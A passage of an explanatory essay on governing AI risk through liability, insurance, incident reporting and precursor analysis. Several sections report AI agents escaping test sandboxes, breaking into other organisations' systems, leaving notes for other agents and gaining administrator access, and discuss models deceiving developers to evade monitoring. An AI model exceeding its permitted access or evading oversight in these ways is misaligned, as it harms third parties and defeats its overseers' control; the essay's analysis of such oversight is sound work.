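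That arrangement makes sense for credit scoring, since the bank knows its customers and the developer can't foresee every use. It doesn't work for the pathogen, because the attacker is the one who gives the model its dangerous purpose. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, including a training-compute threshold, but those apply to the model rather than to a sector.

The new ban on sexual images comes closest to regulating capability. It can apply to a general image generator even if the provider never intended it to make such images. The provider may not put the system on the market if its capabilities make such images a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and it lacks adequate safeguards. Legislators could write a similar rule about weapons advice, but that would be a capability-based instrument, and somebody would have to test what the model can do before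 its release. The European Union explains in the regulation's preamble that even the image ban leaves developers free to build the capability.

### The exception: a physical bottleneck

Sectoral rules can reach a capability-triggered risk if the attacker needs something physical that a regulator controls. Even if a model perfectly explained how to design a nuclear bomb, the attacker would still need plutonium or enriched uranium, which governments already guard. Screening synthetic DNA orders, which Kapoor and Narayanan rely on, works the same way. The regulator doesn't need to know which model the attacker used, or whether the attacker used one at all.

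In the earlier example, there was an 18 per cent chance that at least one of 20 attackers would succeed within a year. If a checkpoint stops nine in ten of the attempts that would otherwise succeed, the chance falls to about 2 per cent. But if half the attackers find a supplier that makes no checks, it rises to about 10 per cent. The protection therefore depends on how many suppliers take part and whether attackers can do without them. A more capable model might help attackers do so by suggesting another route. Some attacks have no such checkpoint. Breaking into a hospital's network, for example, takes little more than a computer and an internet connection, and a regulator cannot sensibly ration either.

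## Liability and insurance: making developers and users pay for harm

Where no checkpoint can stop an attack, a court can still make the attacker, the company that built the model, or an organisation that used it carelessly pay for the damage. *Tort law*, which lets injured people claim compensation from whoever wronged them, already applies to AI. Judges act only after harm has occurred, but the prospect of having to pay can change how a company behaves years earlier, even if no official foresaw the danger.

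### How the prospect of damages induces care

If each wrong refusal costs the claimant $1,000, the national benefits system with a million claims and an error rate of 2 per cent causes an expected $20 million of harm. A vendor that must pay for all of it will commission a $4 million review that halves the error rate, because the review saves it $10 million. It won't spend another $3 million to cut the rate from 1 per cent to 0.9, because that saves only $1 million. Both decisions are also right for society, since the vendor bears the full cost of its errors. But if only one claimant in ten sues and wins, the first review saves the vendor only $1 million, and the vendor has no financial reason to commission it.

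A *negligence* rule makes a company pay for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care, while *strict liability* makes it pay however careful it was. The difference is large for advanced AI because someone who sues for negligence usually has to identify a precaution that the developer should have taken against a foreseeable harm, and researchers often don't know which precautions work. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) adds that developers and deployers can't fully anticipate what an autonomous system will do. A developer that does what its competitors do therefore has a decent defence against a negligence claim. Strict liability gives it a reason to look for better precautions and to consider whether to deploy the model at all.

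Users can be careless too. A hospital can measure how well a sepsis tool works on its own patients, but it would have less reason to if the vendor paid for every missed case. Pearson (2026) argues for protecting end users of AI from negligence claims because the models are complex and unpredictable. This argument is persuasive for someone who asks a chatbot for advice at home, but much less so for a hospital with a statistics department.

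### Shavell's four factors

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, identified four factors that determine when liability controls accidents better than safety regulation does. Applied to AI, these factors lead to different conclusions for harms that grow with use and dangers that arrive with capability.

| Factor | Wrong benefit refusals | A pathogen made with AI help |
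|---|---|---|
| Who knows more about the risk, the companies or the authorities? | The vendor and the welfare office, which hold the data | Divided: developers know their models, governments know more about weapons |
| Can the injurer pay for all the harm? | Usually | No |
| Can the injurer escape being sued? | Often, because each claim is small and the cause is hard to see | Possibly, because nobody may find out which model helped |
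| What does it cost to administer? | A lot per claim, unless claimants sue together | Little before a disaster, but regulating a few developers is cheap too |

The best argument for liability is normally that it leaves the company to work out which precautions are worthwhile, whereas a regulator that sets a standard has to know this itself. The argument holds up well for benefits software but is weaker for the pathogen, because some of the knowledge about what stops amateurs from making weapons is secret. A developer willing to pay for precautions could therefore still underestimate the danger.

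Administrative cost also tends to favour liability, since courts handle only cases where harm occurred, while a regulator supervises everyone. The other two factors favour regulation. In the 1983 working paper, Shavell concluded that activities with significant hazards to health or the environment ought to be directly constrained in important ways. *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) found that neither instrument is always better and that using both is generally best. A regulator with imperfect information makes mistakes, and under liability alone companies take too little care because they may escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay.

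### When the harm is larger than the company

The most serious problem with liability for capability-triggered risks is that the developer may be unable to pay. Suppose a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected cost to society is $1 billion a year. A developer with $10 billion can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is $10 million a year, or 1 per cent of the social cost.

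When a company could cause more harm than it can pay for, its expected liability is the probability of that harm multiplied by its assets. Suppose a developer with $10 billion in assets has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster. Raising the damages to $10 trillion wouldn't change its expected liability, because $1 trillion would already bankrupt it. A safeguard that costs $100 million a year and halves the chance of disaster would save society an expected $500 million a year but save the company only $5 million, so the company has no financial reason to buy it.

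A larger developer with $500 billion of assets would face half of the expected cost, and would buy the safeguard. But this works only if the most dangerous models stay with the richest companies, and a company can also put its riskiest work into a subsidiary with few assets. Executives have other reasons to avoid a catastrophe, including their reputations and their lives, but those would exist without any liability law.

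### Weil's proposal

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, thinks that courts could collect for the catastrophe in advance. Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victim's loss, in cases where AI does a smaller harm that a company can pay for. The extra sum stands in for the catastrophic harm that the company risked and could never have compensated. His argument rests on five premises:

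1. Developers impose risks on outsiders who never agreed to them.
2. Most of the expected harm lies in catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate.
3. Some of the failures that could lead to a catastrophe also cause smaller harms first.
4. Courts can estimate the catastrophic risk, and its connection to the smaller harm, well enough to set an award.
5. Developers who expect such awards will reduce the catastrophic risk itself.

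The first two are hard to dispute if one accepts that advanced AI carries a catastrophic risk at all. The others need more support.

In the example above, the company could never pay for $990 billion of the harm, which has an expected value of $990 million a year. If related smaller harms occur on average once in ten years, each award must be $9.9 billion to make up the difference, which the company can just about pay. If they occur once in a hundred years, each award must be $99 billion, far more than the company has. Weil's scheme therefore needs smaller harms to be fairly frequent or companies to be able to draw on a lot of money. This is one reason he would also make insurance compulsory, with requirements that scale with a model's dangerous capabilities, as the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* describes. With $50 billion of insurance, the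 same company could pay large enough awards even if the smaller harms occurred only about once in 60 years.

The third premise looks stronger for some dangers than it did a few years ago. Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* lists incidents from 2026 in which unreleased models got out of their test environments. About 700 OpenAI agents broke into secure systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during testing, and Google revealed that Gemini had hacked three companies. The victims can calculate their losses from these intrusions, and an agent exceeding its limits is plausibly the kind of failure that could lead to a much worse loss of control. The intrusions also happened before release, when sectoral rules hardly apply.

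There may be no such case for the pathogen. A *near miss* in the strict sense is an event that almost caused harm, and nobody can sue unless someone was harmed. The five cases of suspicious biological work that Anthropic reported in September 2026 could be valuable to a safety regulator, but they can't support a lawsuit without a victim.

On the fourth premise, the award is proportional to the probability of catastrophe, which people disagree about. Awards based on the AI experts' median estimate in the 2022 tournament would be about eight times those based on the experienced forecasters' median. American constitutional law is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation would be constitutional. If an intrusion cost its victim $5 million, an award of $9.9 billion would be nearly 2,000 times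 that. A statute with a published formula would give developers fair notice, but the awards might still be unconstitutional.

The fifth premise is the most interesting because a company might prevent the lawsuits without reducing the danger. In a comment under *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil agrees that developers could have strong incentives to eliminate smaller "warning shot" harms without doing much about the catastrophic risk. He proposes basing the award on an *elasticity*, the percentage by which the catastrophic risk falls when a developer reduces the smaller harm by 1 per cent. If better containment cuts break-ins by 10 per cent and the catastrophic risk by 8 per cent, the elasticity is 0.8 and the award should be large. If the developer can prevent the smaller harm just by blocking its agents from one website, the elasticity is close to zero and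 the award should be too. This is the right quantity in theory, but it is hard to see how a jury would measure it.

Weil also wants strict liability. *Your AI Breaks It?* compares frontier AI development to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. American courts call such activities "abnormally dangerous" because they are uncommon and can create large risks even when people are careful. Whoever undertakes them pays for the harm. Developing frontier models is uncommon, but it is less clear whether a court would call it abnormally dangerous when hundreds of millions of people use the resulting product for ordinary tasks such as homework.

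### Criminals, causes and lost benefits

Even strict liability requires a victim to show that the defendant's product caused the harm. After a biological attack, investigators would have to identify the attacker, recover the conversations with the model, and establish that the attack would have failed without the model. If the attacker used downloaded weights on a private computer, there may be no record of those conversations.

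*Holding AI Accountable* (Lior 2024) considers *market-share liability* among the existing doctrines that courts might apply to AI. The California Supreme Court adopted it in 1980 for people harmed by DES, a pregnancy drug that many companies had made to the same formula. Victims could not tell whose pills their mothers had taken, so each manufacturer was to pay according to its share of sales. The method is a poor fit for AI-assisted attacks because models may differ in whether they give correct weapons advice, and a company's share of ordinary customers is a poor guide to which model an attacker chose.

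A claim against a developer is even harder to win when someone used the model to commit a deliberate crime, because courts often hold that the crime ends the developer's responsibility unless it was foreseeable. Developers who test their models for weapons advice can hardly argue that misuse was unforeseeable. But legislators can still shield an industry, as Congress did in 2005 when it barred most lawsuits against gun makers over crimes committed with their guns. Florida's attorney general, by contrast, wants to make AI companies criminally liable when their chatbots aid crimes, according to *Florida AG Proposes Criminal Liability for AI Chatbots That Aid Crimes* (Nair, 2026).

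Opponents of heavy liability also worry that it would deter developers from building useful models, because a developer receives only part of the benefit its model creates. Suppose a model brings society $3 billion of benefit and $1 billion of expected harm, and the developer earns $800 million. Society would gain a net $2 billion, but a developer that had to pay for all the harm would lose $200 million and abandon the model. This is a good objection to full liability without other policies. Exempting the developer from paying for harm is a poor remedy, though, because it subsidises dangerous models more than safe ones. Research grants or prizes could reward the benefits without doing that.

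These difficulties matter to a dispute over how far AI governance should rely on liability. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argue that tort law should mostly fill gaps until there is proper regulation. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability directly addresses the core problem of frontier AI. Weil's case is reasonably strong for agents that break into computers, where there are victims, logs and repeated small losses. For engineered pathogens, van der Merwe and his co-authors have the stronger case, because the first lawsuit a developer faces may bankrupt it.

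### What nuclear law did instead

The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power. In the 1950s private insurers would cover a reactor for no more than about $60 million, and companies would not build reactors if one accident could ruin them. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited their liability and guaranteed a fund for victims.

Today the operator of a large reactor site must carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country contributes up to about $158 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. In a serious accident, operators also give up most of their legal defences, so that victims don't have to prove negligence. If the damage exceeds the $16 billion or so available, Congress decides what to do.

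The arrangement makes compensation quicker and more certain, but it leaves the worst cases largely uncovered. Japan's government has estimated the cost of the Fukushima accident at more than 20 trillion yen, well over $100 billion. An American operator would have little financial reason to guard against losses above the cap, and federal licensing and inspection are supposed to make it take that extra care. The Three Mile Island accident of 1979, a partial meltdown that released little radiation, cost the insurance pool about $71 million. The accident nearly became far worse, but the pool paid only for the harm that people could claim for.

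AI developers could set up a similar pool. If five of them each promised to pay $10 billion after an accident, victims would have $50 billion, and each company would have a reason to watch the others' safety practices. The pool would still cover only 5 per cent of a $1 trillion harm. Pooling is also harder for AI than for nuclear power because models, unlike reactors, can be downloaded. A pool of large developers would collect nothing from a small company that published a dangerous model and then closed.

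### Why insurers are backing away

Insurance can make policyholders more careful as well as compensate victims. An insurer that covers thousands of welfare offices sees their claims, learns which systems fail, and can charge careless offices more. The insurer needs data on past losses to calculate premiums, and it needs losses that don't all happen at once.

AI often fails the second condition because thousands of customers may rely on the same model, so one fault can produce thousands of claims in the same week. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026, and the insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for some of its business policies. Other insurers are willing to cover AI. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, began selling cover for losses when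 an AI system performs worse than expected.

Catastrophic risks fail both conditions. Insurers would have to set the premium for the earlier 1-in-1,000 risk by judgement, and all US property and casualty insurers together have a capital surplus of roughly $1 trillion to cover hurricanes and everything else. If a government required full cover for a $1 trillion harm, no developer could buy it, so the rule would amount to a ban. Requiring $50 billion of cover might be feasible with state support, but the public would still bear the remaining $950 billion.

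### The law in December 2026

In the European Union, the revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and counts software, including AI, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products put on the market after that date. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or causal link that is likely but excessively difficult to prove because of technical complexity. A third party's role in the damage doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability, which may help people injured when hackers exploit a faulty product.

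The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of personal data, but not purely financial loss. Someone whose benefits were wrongly refused therefore can't use it to recover the money. A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to prove fault in national lawsuits over a wider range of harms. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

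American courts have mostly dealt with chatbots and suicide. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after the death of her 14-year-old son, and in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let the product liability claim proceed. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* cites the decision as a sign that courts are beginning to treat AI systems as products. Character.AI and Google, the other main defendant, agreed in January 2026 to settle that case and several similar ones, so no higher court ruled on the question. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide, and OpenAI denied responsibility. Within months of that suit, OpenAI introduced parental controls and Character.AI stopped minors from holding open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Regulators and journalists were also pressing the companies, but companies adding safeguards after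 being sued is roughly how liability should work for a harm that grows with use.

California's SB 53 does little to make developers and users pay for harm. Legislators gave up liability provisions during negotiations, according to *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025). The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small compared with an expected harm of $1 billion a year.

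The AI LEAD Act of 2025, one of several broader proposals in Congress, would let individuals, state attorneys general and the federal Attorney General sue developers for defective design, failure to warn and similar faults, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *One Pager AI LEAD Act*. Two provisions address Shavell's worries. Foreign developers would have to name a US agent to receive lawsuits before deploying AI in the country, as the committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act* explains. And a company that merely uses the system could ask to be dismissed from a case only if the developer is available and solvent, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025).

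The break-ins by AI agents prompted narrower bills in autumn 2026. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). On 7 October, Representative Lori Trahan published a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents harm them (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Both proposals address the cases in which liability is most likely to work against a capability-triggered risk, but neither would make a bankrupt company pay damages.

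Senate negotiators have also discussed a "duty of care" that would require developers to design products to prevent catastrophic risks, according to Rozen's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (2026). The same talks covered a federal power to block releases. Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps. Unlike ordinary damages, such a duty could apply before anyone is hurt, but someone would still have to decide what counts as reasonable.

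Senator Cynthia Lummis has proposed immunity in place of more liability. Her bill would protect developers from some claims over AI used by licensed professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, if the developers publish a description of the model and its key design specifications, PYMNTS reported. ARI's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) explains that such bargains let companies be more open about their practices without fearing lawsuits. That openness could help a doctor who needs to know a tool's error rate. The bill has little bearing on a pathogen attack, since the attacker is unlikely to be a licensed professional using the model at work.

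None of the autumn proposals had become law by early November. EconoTimes reported then, in *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026), that Democrats had won both chambers of Congress and planned to take up company liability after January. President Trump had suggested in September that the government's existing powers were sufficient, so he may veto a bill that passes.

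## How post-market monitoring and incident reporting work

Lawsuits, fines and recalls depend on someone noticing that a product does harm. *Post-market monitoring* is the systematic collection of evidence about a system once it is in use. Incident reporting sends part of that evidence to an authority, which can compare it with evidence from elsewhere and order a correction.

### From a faulty update to a fix

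Suppose a hundred welfare offices use the same software to decide claims. The vendor releases an update that misreads the income of people with two part-time jobs, so the software starts wrongly refusing some of their claims.

Someone first has to detect the fault. The vendor may have automatic alarms, but the software hasn't crashed and total refusals have risen only slightly, so a caseworker or claimant may well notice first. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. Operators watch such services closely for faults. Wrong answers from software that otherwise runs smoothly are harder to detect automatically, so people probably report a larger share of errors like wrongful refusals.

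A chatbot developer depends more on automation, because nobody could read every conversation. Fast classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as harmful and harmless, screen conversations as they happen. Slower, more thorough ones check what the fast ones flagged, and other programs search stored logs.

A single classifier can raise too many false alerts for people to review. Suppose 100 out of 100 million daily conversations are dangerous. A classifier that catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest will raise 90 correct alerts and about 100,000 false ones. If a second classifier catches 90 per cent of the dangerous conversations it receives and passes on 1 per cent of the false alerts, about 1,080 alerts remain, 81 of them correct. People can read that many, but the two classifiers together have missed 19 dangerous conversations.

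The next step is triage, in which someone decides whether an alert or complaint is genuine and how urgent it is. The AI industry has no standard scale for urgency, so one vendor may treat a complaint as urgent when another would consider it routine.

The vendor also has to keep logs that show an investigator which version of the software ran, what the claimant entered, what the software recommended and whether the caseworker checked it. If the vendor deletes its logs after a month and an appeal takes three, nobody can establish these facts. The EU's AI Act will require providers and users of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months. Longer storage increases the privacy risk, because logs contain personal data, and Sidhu and colleagues note that attackers can recover sensitive information even from pseudonymised records.

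The vendor then reports to an authority, and investigators look for the cause, which might be the update, the data, or caseworkers who accept every recommendation. On the European Commission's draft form, the vendor at first gives only what went wrong and the likely cause, and leaves the root cause for a final report. The OECD's framework calls for much more detail at the outset. The shorter form seems better for a warning, provided somebody investigates afterwards.

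Finally, the vendor corrects the software, or an authority makes it do so. That may not require new legislation. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that existing regulators could deal with some of the risks that a reporting system uncovers.

Everyone involved sees a different part of the event:

| Who | What they can see | What they usually can't see |
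|---|---|---|
| Claimant | The refusal and their own circumstances | Other people's refusals, or whether AI was involved |
| Welfare office | Its own decisions, complaints and appeals | Changes inside the software; other offices' cases |
| Vendor | Software versions and errors across all its customers | Claimants' true circumstances |
| Developer of the underlying model | Requests to the model and its answers | What the office does with the answers |
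| Authority | Reports from many vendors and offices | Anything that nobody reports |

### What companies must report

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report a *serious incident*. This is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
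- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. The deadline is normally 15 days after it becomes aware of the incident. This falls to 10 days if the system may have caused a death, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins, and to two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", under *Article 73* of the Act. According to the law firm Freshfields, the welfare office must report the incident itself if it can't reach the vendor within 24 hours, and the authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of hearing about the incident.

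The clause on fundamental rights may require a vendor to report benefit errors even if nobody is physically hurt. Refusals that discriminate against disabled claimants could qualify, though an ordinary arithmetic mistake might not. A near miss doesn't qualify, because one of the listed harms must already have happened. Authorities will probably receive few of these reports before December 2027, when the high-risk duties for listed uses begin.

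Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report incidents to the EU's AI Office. The European Commission (2025) left this duty out of its draft guidance on high-risk systems. The code of practice for those models gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights. The Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in November 2026, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

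California's SB 53 uses the term *critical safety incident*, which has four limbs:

1. Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

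The first three limbs require harm. If thieves copy a model's weights and nobody has been injured yet, the first limb doesn't apply, even though the thieves can keep using the model for years. The fourth limb can apply before anyone is hurt, but only to deception. A break-in like the one OpenAI's agents carried out at Hugging Face could fall outside all four.

New York adopted California's definition of an incident, according to Sidhu and colleagues. Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI safety law when its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the act as closely mirroring California's framework, and the accounting firm KPMG gives a single incident definition in its comparison of the three states.

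| Law | Trigger | Usual deadline | Authority | Takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same definition | 72 hours | New state technology office (DIGIT) | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois AI Safety Measures Act | Closely similar definition | 72 hours | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 |

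Developers in California must report an incident to an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The Illinois bill also had a 24-hour deadline for such cases, according to Developments Today's *Illinois is moving to set a state baseline for frontier model oversight*.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three laws, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. That is a reasonable argument against detailed rules on how developers build models. But a reporting duty also contains a prescriptive rule, the definition of an incident, which can go out of date too.

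Whether people notice and report cases at all matters more than how quickly the company must report them. If the six-month response in the earlier example of the fast-growing product included 15 days for the company's report, cutting this to 72 hours would spare about 25 of the 250 people harmed, but poor reporting added far more harm than that.

### California's first year

California's Office of Emergency Services runs a confidential online portal where developers report critical safety incidents and submit summaries of the risks from internal use. Members of the public can also report incidents there, according to the office's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. This is sensible because someone outside the company may see the harm first.

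Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the system works. Incident reports are exempt from public records requests, according to the California Legislature's digest of the bill. Starting in 2027, the office must send the Legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about incidents.

In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) conclude that California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

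In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to work on expanded incident reporting, among other measures (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November, after dozens of incidents in which models had escaped their test environments. They include wider reporting and a state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026), but the four limbs are still the law for now.

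Federal rules could eventually replace some state incident reporting, since SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services recognise federal reporting requirements that are equivalent or stricter. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, defines critical safety incidents more broadly than state laws do in some respects and more narrowly in others, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

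### Public databases and the press

People outside government learn about many AI incidents from public databases. The OECD's monitor searches reputable news media for reports of harm. The AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository also accept submissions from the public, and the AI Incident Database has a leaderboard to encourage contributors.

These databases can show that a type of harm has happened, and sometimes how, but they are a poor guide to how often it happens. A journalist is much more likely to write about a chatbot linked to a death than about one person who lost a month's benefits. A national benefits system could wrongly refuse thousands of people without appearing in any database. The number of entries may also rise just because news editors have become more interested in AI.

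Calculating an error rate also requires the number of decisions the system made, which news stories seldom include. Comparing types of incident is difficult too, because although the AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes, Sidhu and colleagues found that nobody has applied any of them to the whole collection.

### Why pilots report near misses

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning hadn't reached TWA's.

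The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots had reason not to report their mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA began collecting the reports instead. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics have since sent in more than two million reports.

Several protections make it safe to file a report. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares a report. The FAA may not use the reports to punish people, except in cases of accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation in another way, it will generally waive the penalty for someone who filed a report within ten days, as long as the mistake was unintentional and the person had no violations in the previous five years. NASA also sends alerts about hazards, so a pilot who reports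 a confusing approach can see that the report was useful.

The AI laws have copied parts of this. California's portal is confidential, and New York also exempts its reports from public records law, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Illinois requires confidential channels for employees to raise safety concerns, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. California also partly separates collecting reports from enforcement, because the Office of Emergency Services receives the reports and the attorney general seeks the penalties.

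None of the three states offers anything like the FAA's waiver to a company that reports its own mistake. The whistleblower rules only protect employees from retaliation. Late amendments to SB 53 narrowed the group of employees it covers, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The final text protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so the law may not protect an engineer elsewhere in the company who finds a problem.

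The larger gap is in what people can report. Aviation routinely collects reports of near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 per cent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

Copying aviation's incident reporting system completely would be difficult. There are hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a handful of frontier developers, so removing a company's name from a report may not hide its identity. Waiving penalties would also be harder to justify for a large company that had profited from a careless decision than for a pilot who misread a chart.

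### Finding a pattern in many small harms

The pipeline works best when one fault produces many similar cases. Suppose each of the hundred welfare offices decides 1,000 claims a month and normally refuses 20 wrongly. The faulty update raises this to 30. One office can't be sure that anything has changed. If the errors are independent, chance alone will produce 30 or more in about 2 per cent of months, so about two of the hundred offices would see that many in an ordinary month.

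An authority that hears from all hundred offices sees 3,000 wrong refusals where it expected 2,000. Chance alone would typically move that total by only about 45, the square root of 2,000, so the authority can be confident that something has gone wrong.

The pattern is still visible when most cases go unreported. If the authority hears of only one case in ten, it receives 300 reports where it expected 200, a difference well above the typical variation of about 14. This works only if people keep reporting at the same rate. A newspaper article that encouraged more claimants to complain could produce the same increase with no fault in the software. The authority can check a random sample of decisions to find out which explanation is right.

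If the vendor files the thousand extra refusals as a single incident, the authority learns about the fault but not how many refusals it caused. Sidhu and colleagues list counting as an open problem because current definitions don't settle whether a recurring failure is one incident or many.

Once investigators know the cause, the offices can also search their records for everyone with two part-time jobs and correct any wrong refusals, including those of people who never complained. The vendor can send a corrected version to all hundred offices at once. Somebody still has to check that every office installs it, since many healthcare organisations kept using the first Epic sepsis model after researchers had published its faults.

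## Whether incident reports can warn before a danger threshold is crossed

An authority can find the fault in the welfare software because it harms a thousand people in the same way. If a danger could kill thousands the first time it does any harm, the authority has to learn from *precursors*, events that make a worse one more likely or show that it has become possible. Precursors give useful warning under four conditions:

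1. The catastrophe has intermediate steps.
2. Somebody can see those steps.
3. They happen often enough to count.
4. The warning comes early enough to act on.

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power, and they found the open valve after about 20 minutes. Engineers at the company that had designed the reactor urged their employer to warn other plants. In March 1979 a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, a plant of similar design. The operators there made the same mistake, and part of the core melted. Engineers who understood the reactor had recognized the danger from a single incident eighteen months earlier, but their warning never reached the people who needed it.

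### How nuclear regulators use precursors

Since 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has estimated how close incidents at nuclear plants come to a serious accident. Its analysts take whatever failed as given, list the barriers that were still working, and calculate the chance that those would have failed too. An incident counts as a precursor if this chance of core damage is at least one in a million. If a type of precursor happens f times a year, and the remaining barriers fail with probability c, it leads to an accident about f × c times a year. Adding this up for all the types gives an estimate of the accident rate, even if there has never been an accident.

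The same calculation works for an AI developer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that its agents escape their *sandbox*, the isolated test environment, four times a year, and that three barriers stand between an escape and serious damage to another organisation.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Escapes per year (f) | 4 | 2 |
| Developer's monitoring misses the escape | 10% | 50% |
| Network controls fail to contain the agent | 20% | 50% |
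| The other organisation's security fails | 5% | 40% |
| All three fail (c) | 0.1% | 10% |
| Accidents per year (f × c) | 0.004 | 0.2 |

The old model causes an accident about once every 250 years. The developer then improves its sandbox, which halves the number of escapes, and trains a model that is much better at hacking. A regulator that counts escapes sees an improvement, but the accident rate has risen fiftyfold, to one every five years.

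This is a much smaller problem for reactors, because a plant runs for decades with roughly the same equipment, so old events remain informative. An AI developer may replace its model within months. The numbers for c then describe the old model and, like a clean record for earlier models, are little evidence about the new one.

Reports can reveal the change sooner if they record which barriers failed. The new model would escape about four times in two years. If monitoring still missed only 10 per cent of escapes, it would have a 5 per cent chance of missing at least two of the four. If it now misses half, the chance is 69 per cent. Two missed escapes would therefore be a strong hint that monitoring had become less effective, but two years is a long time to wait for that evidence.

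### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-documented test of these conditions is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives most of the dates below. The agents, running with reduced safeguards, were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. They were not permitted to use the internet but could reach Artifactory, an internal service that supplies software packages.

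| 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, one left a note for other agents in Artifactory | – |
| Late May | Reached the internet through Artifactory | A team saw this and some use of the message board |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to Artifactory | Received a security alert and let the evaluation continue |
| 4–8 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | Rebuilt it, then resumed the tests |
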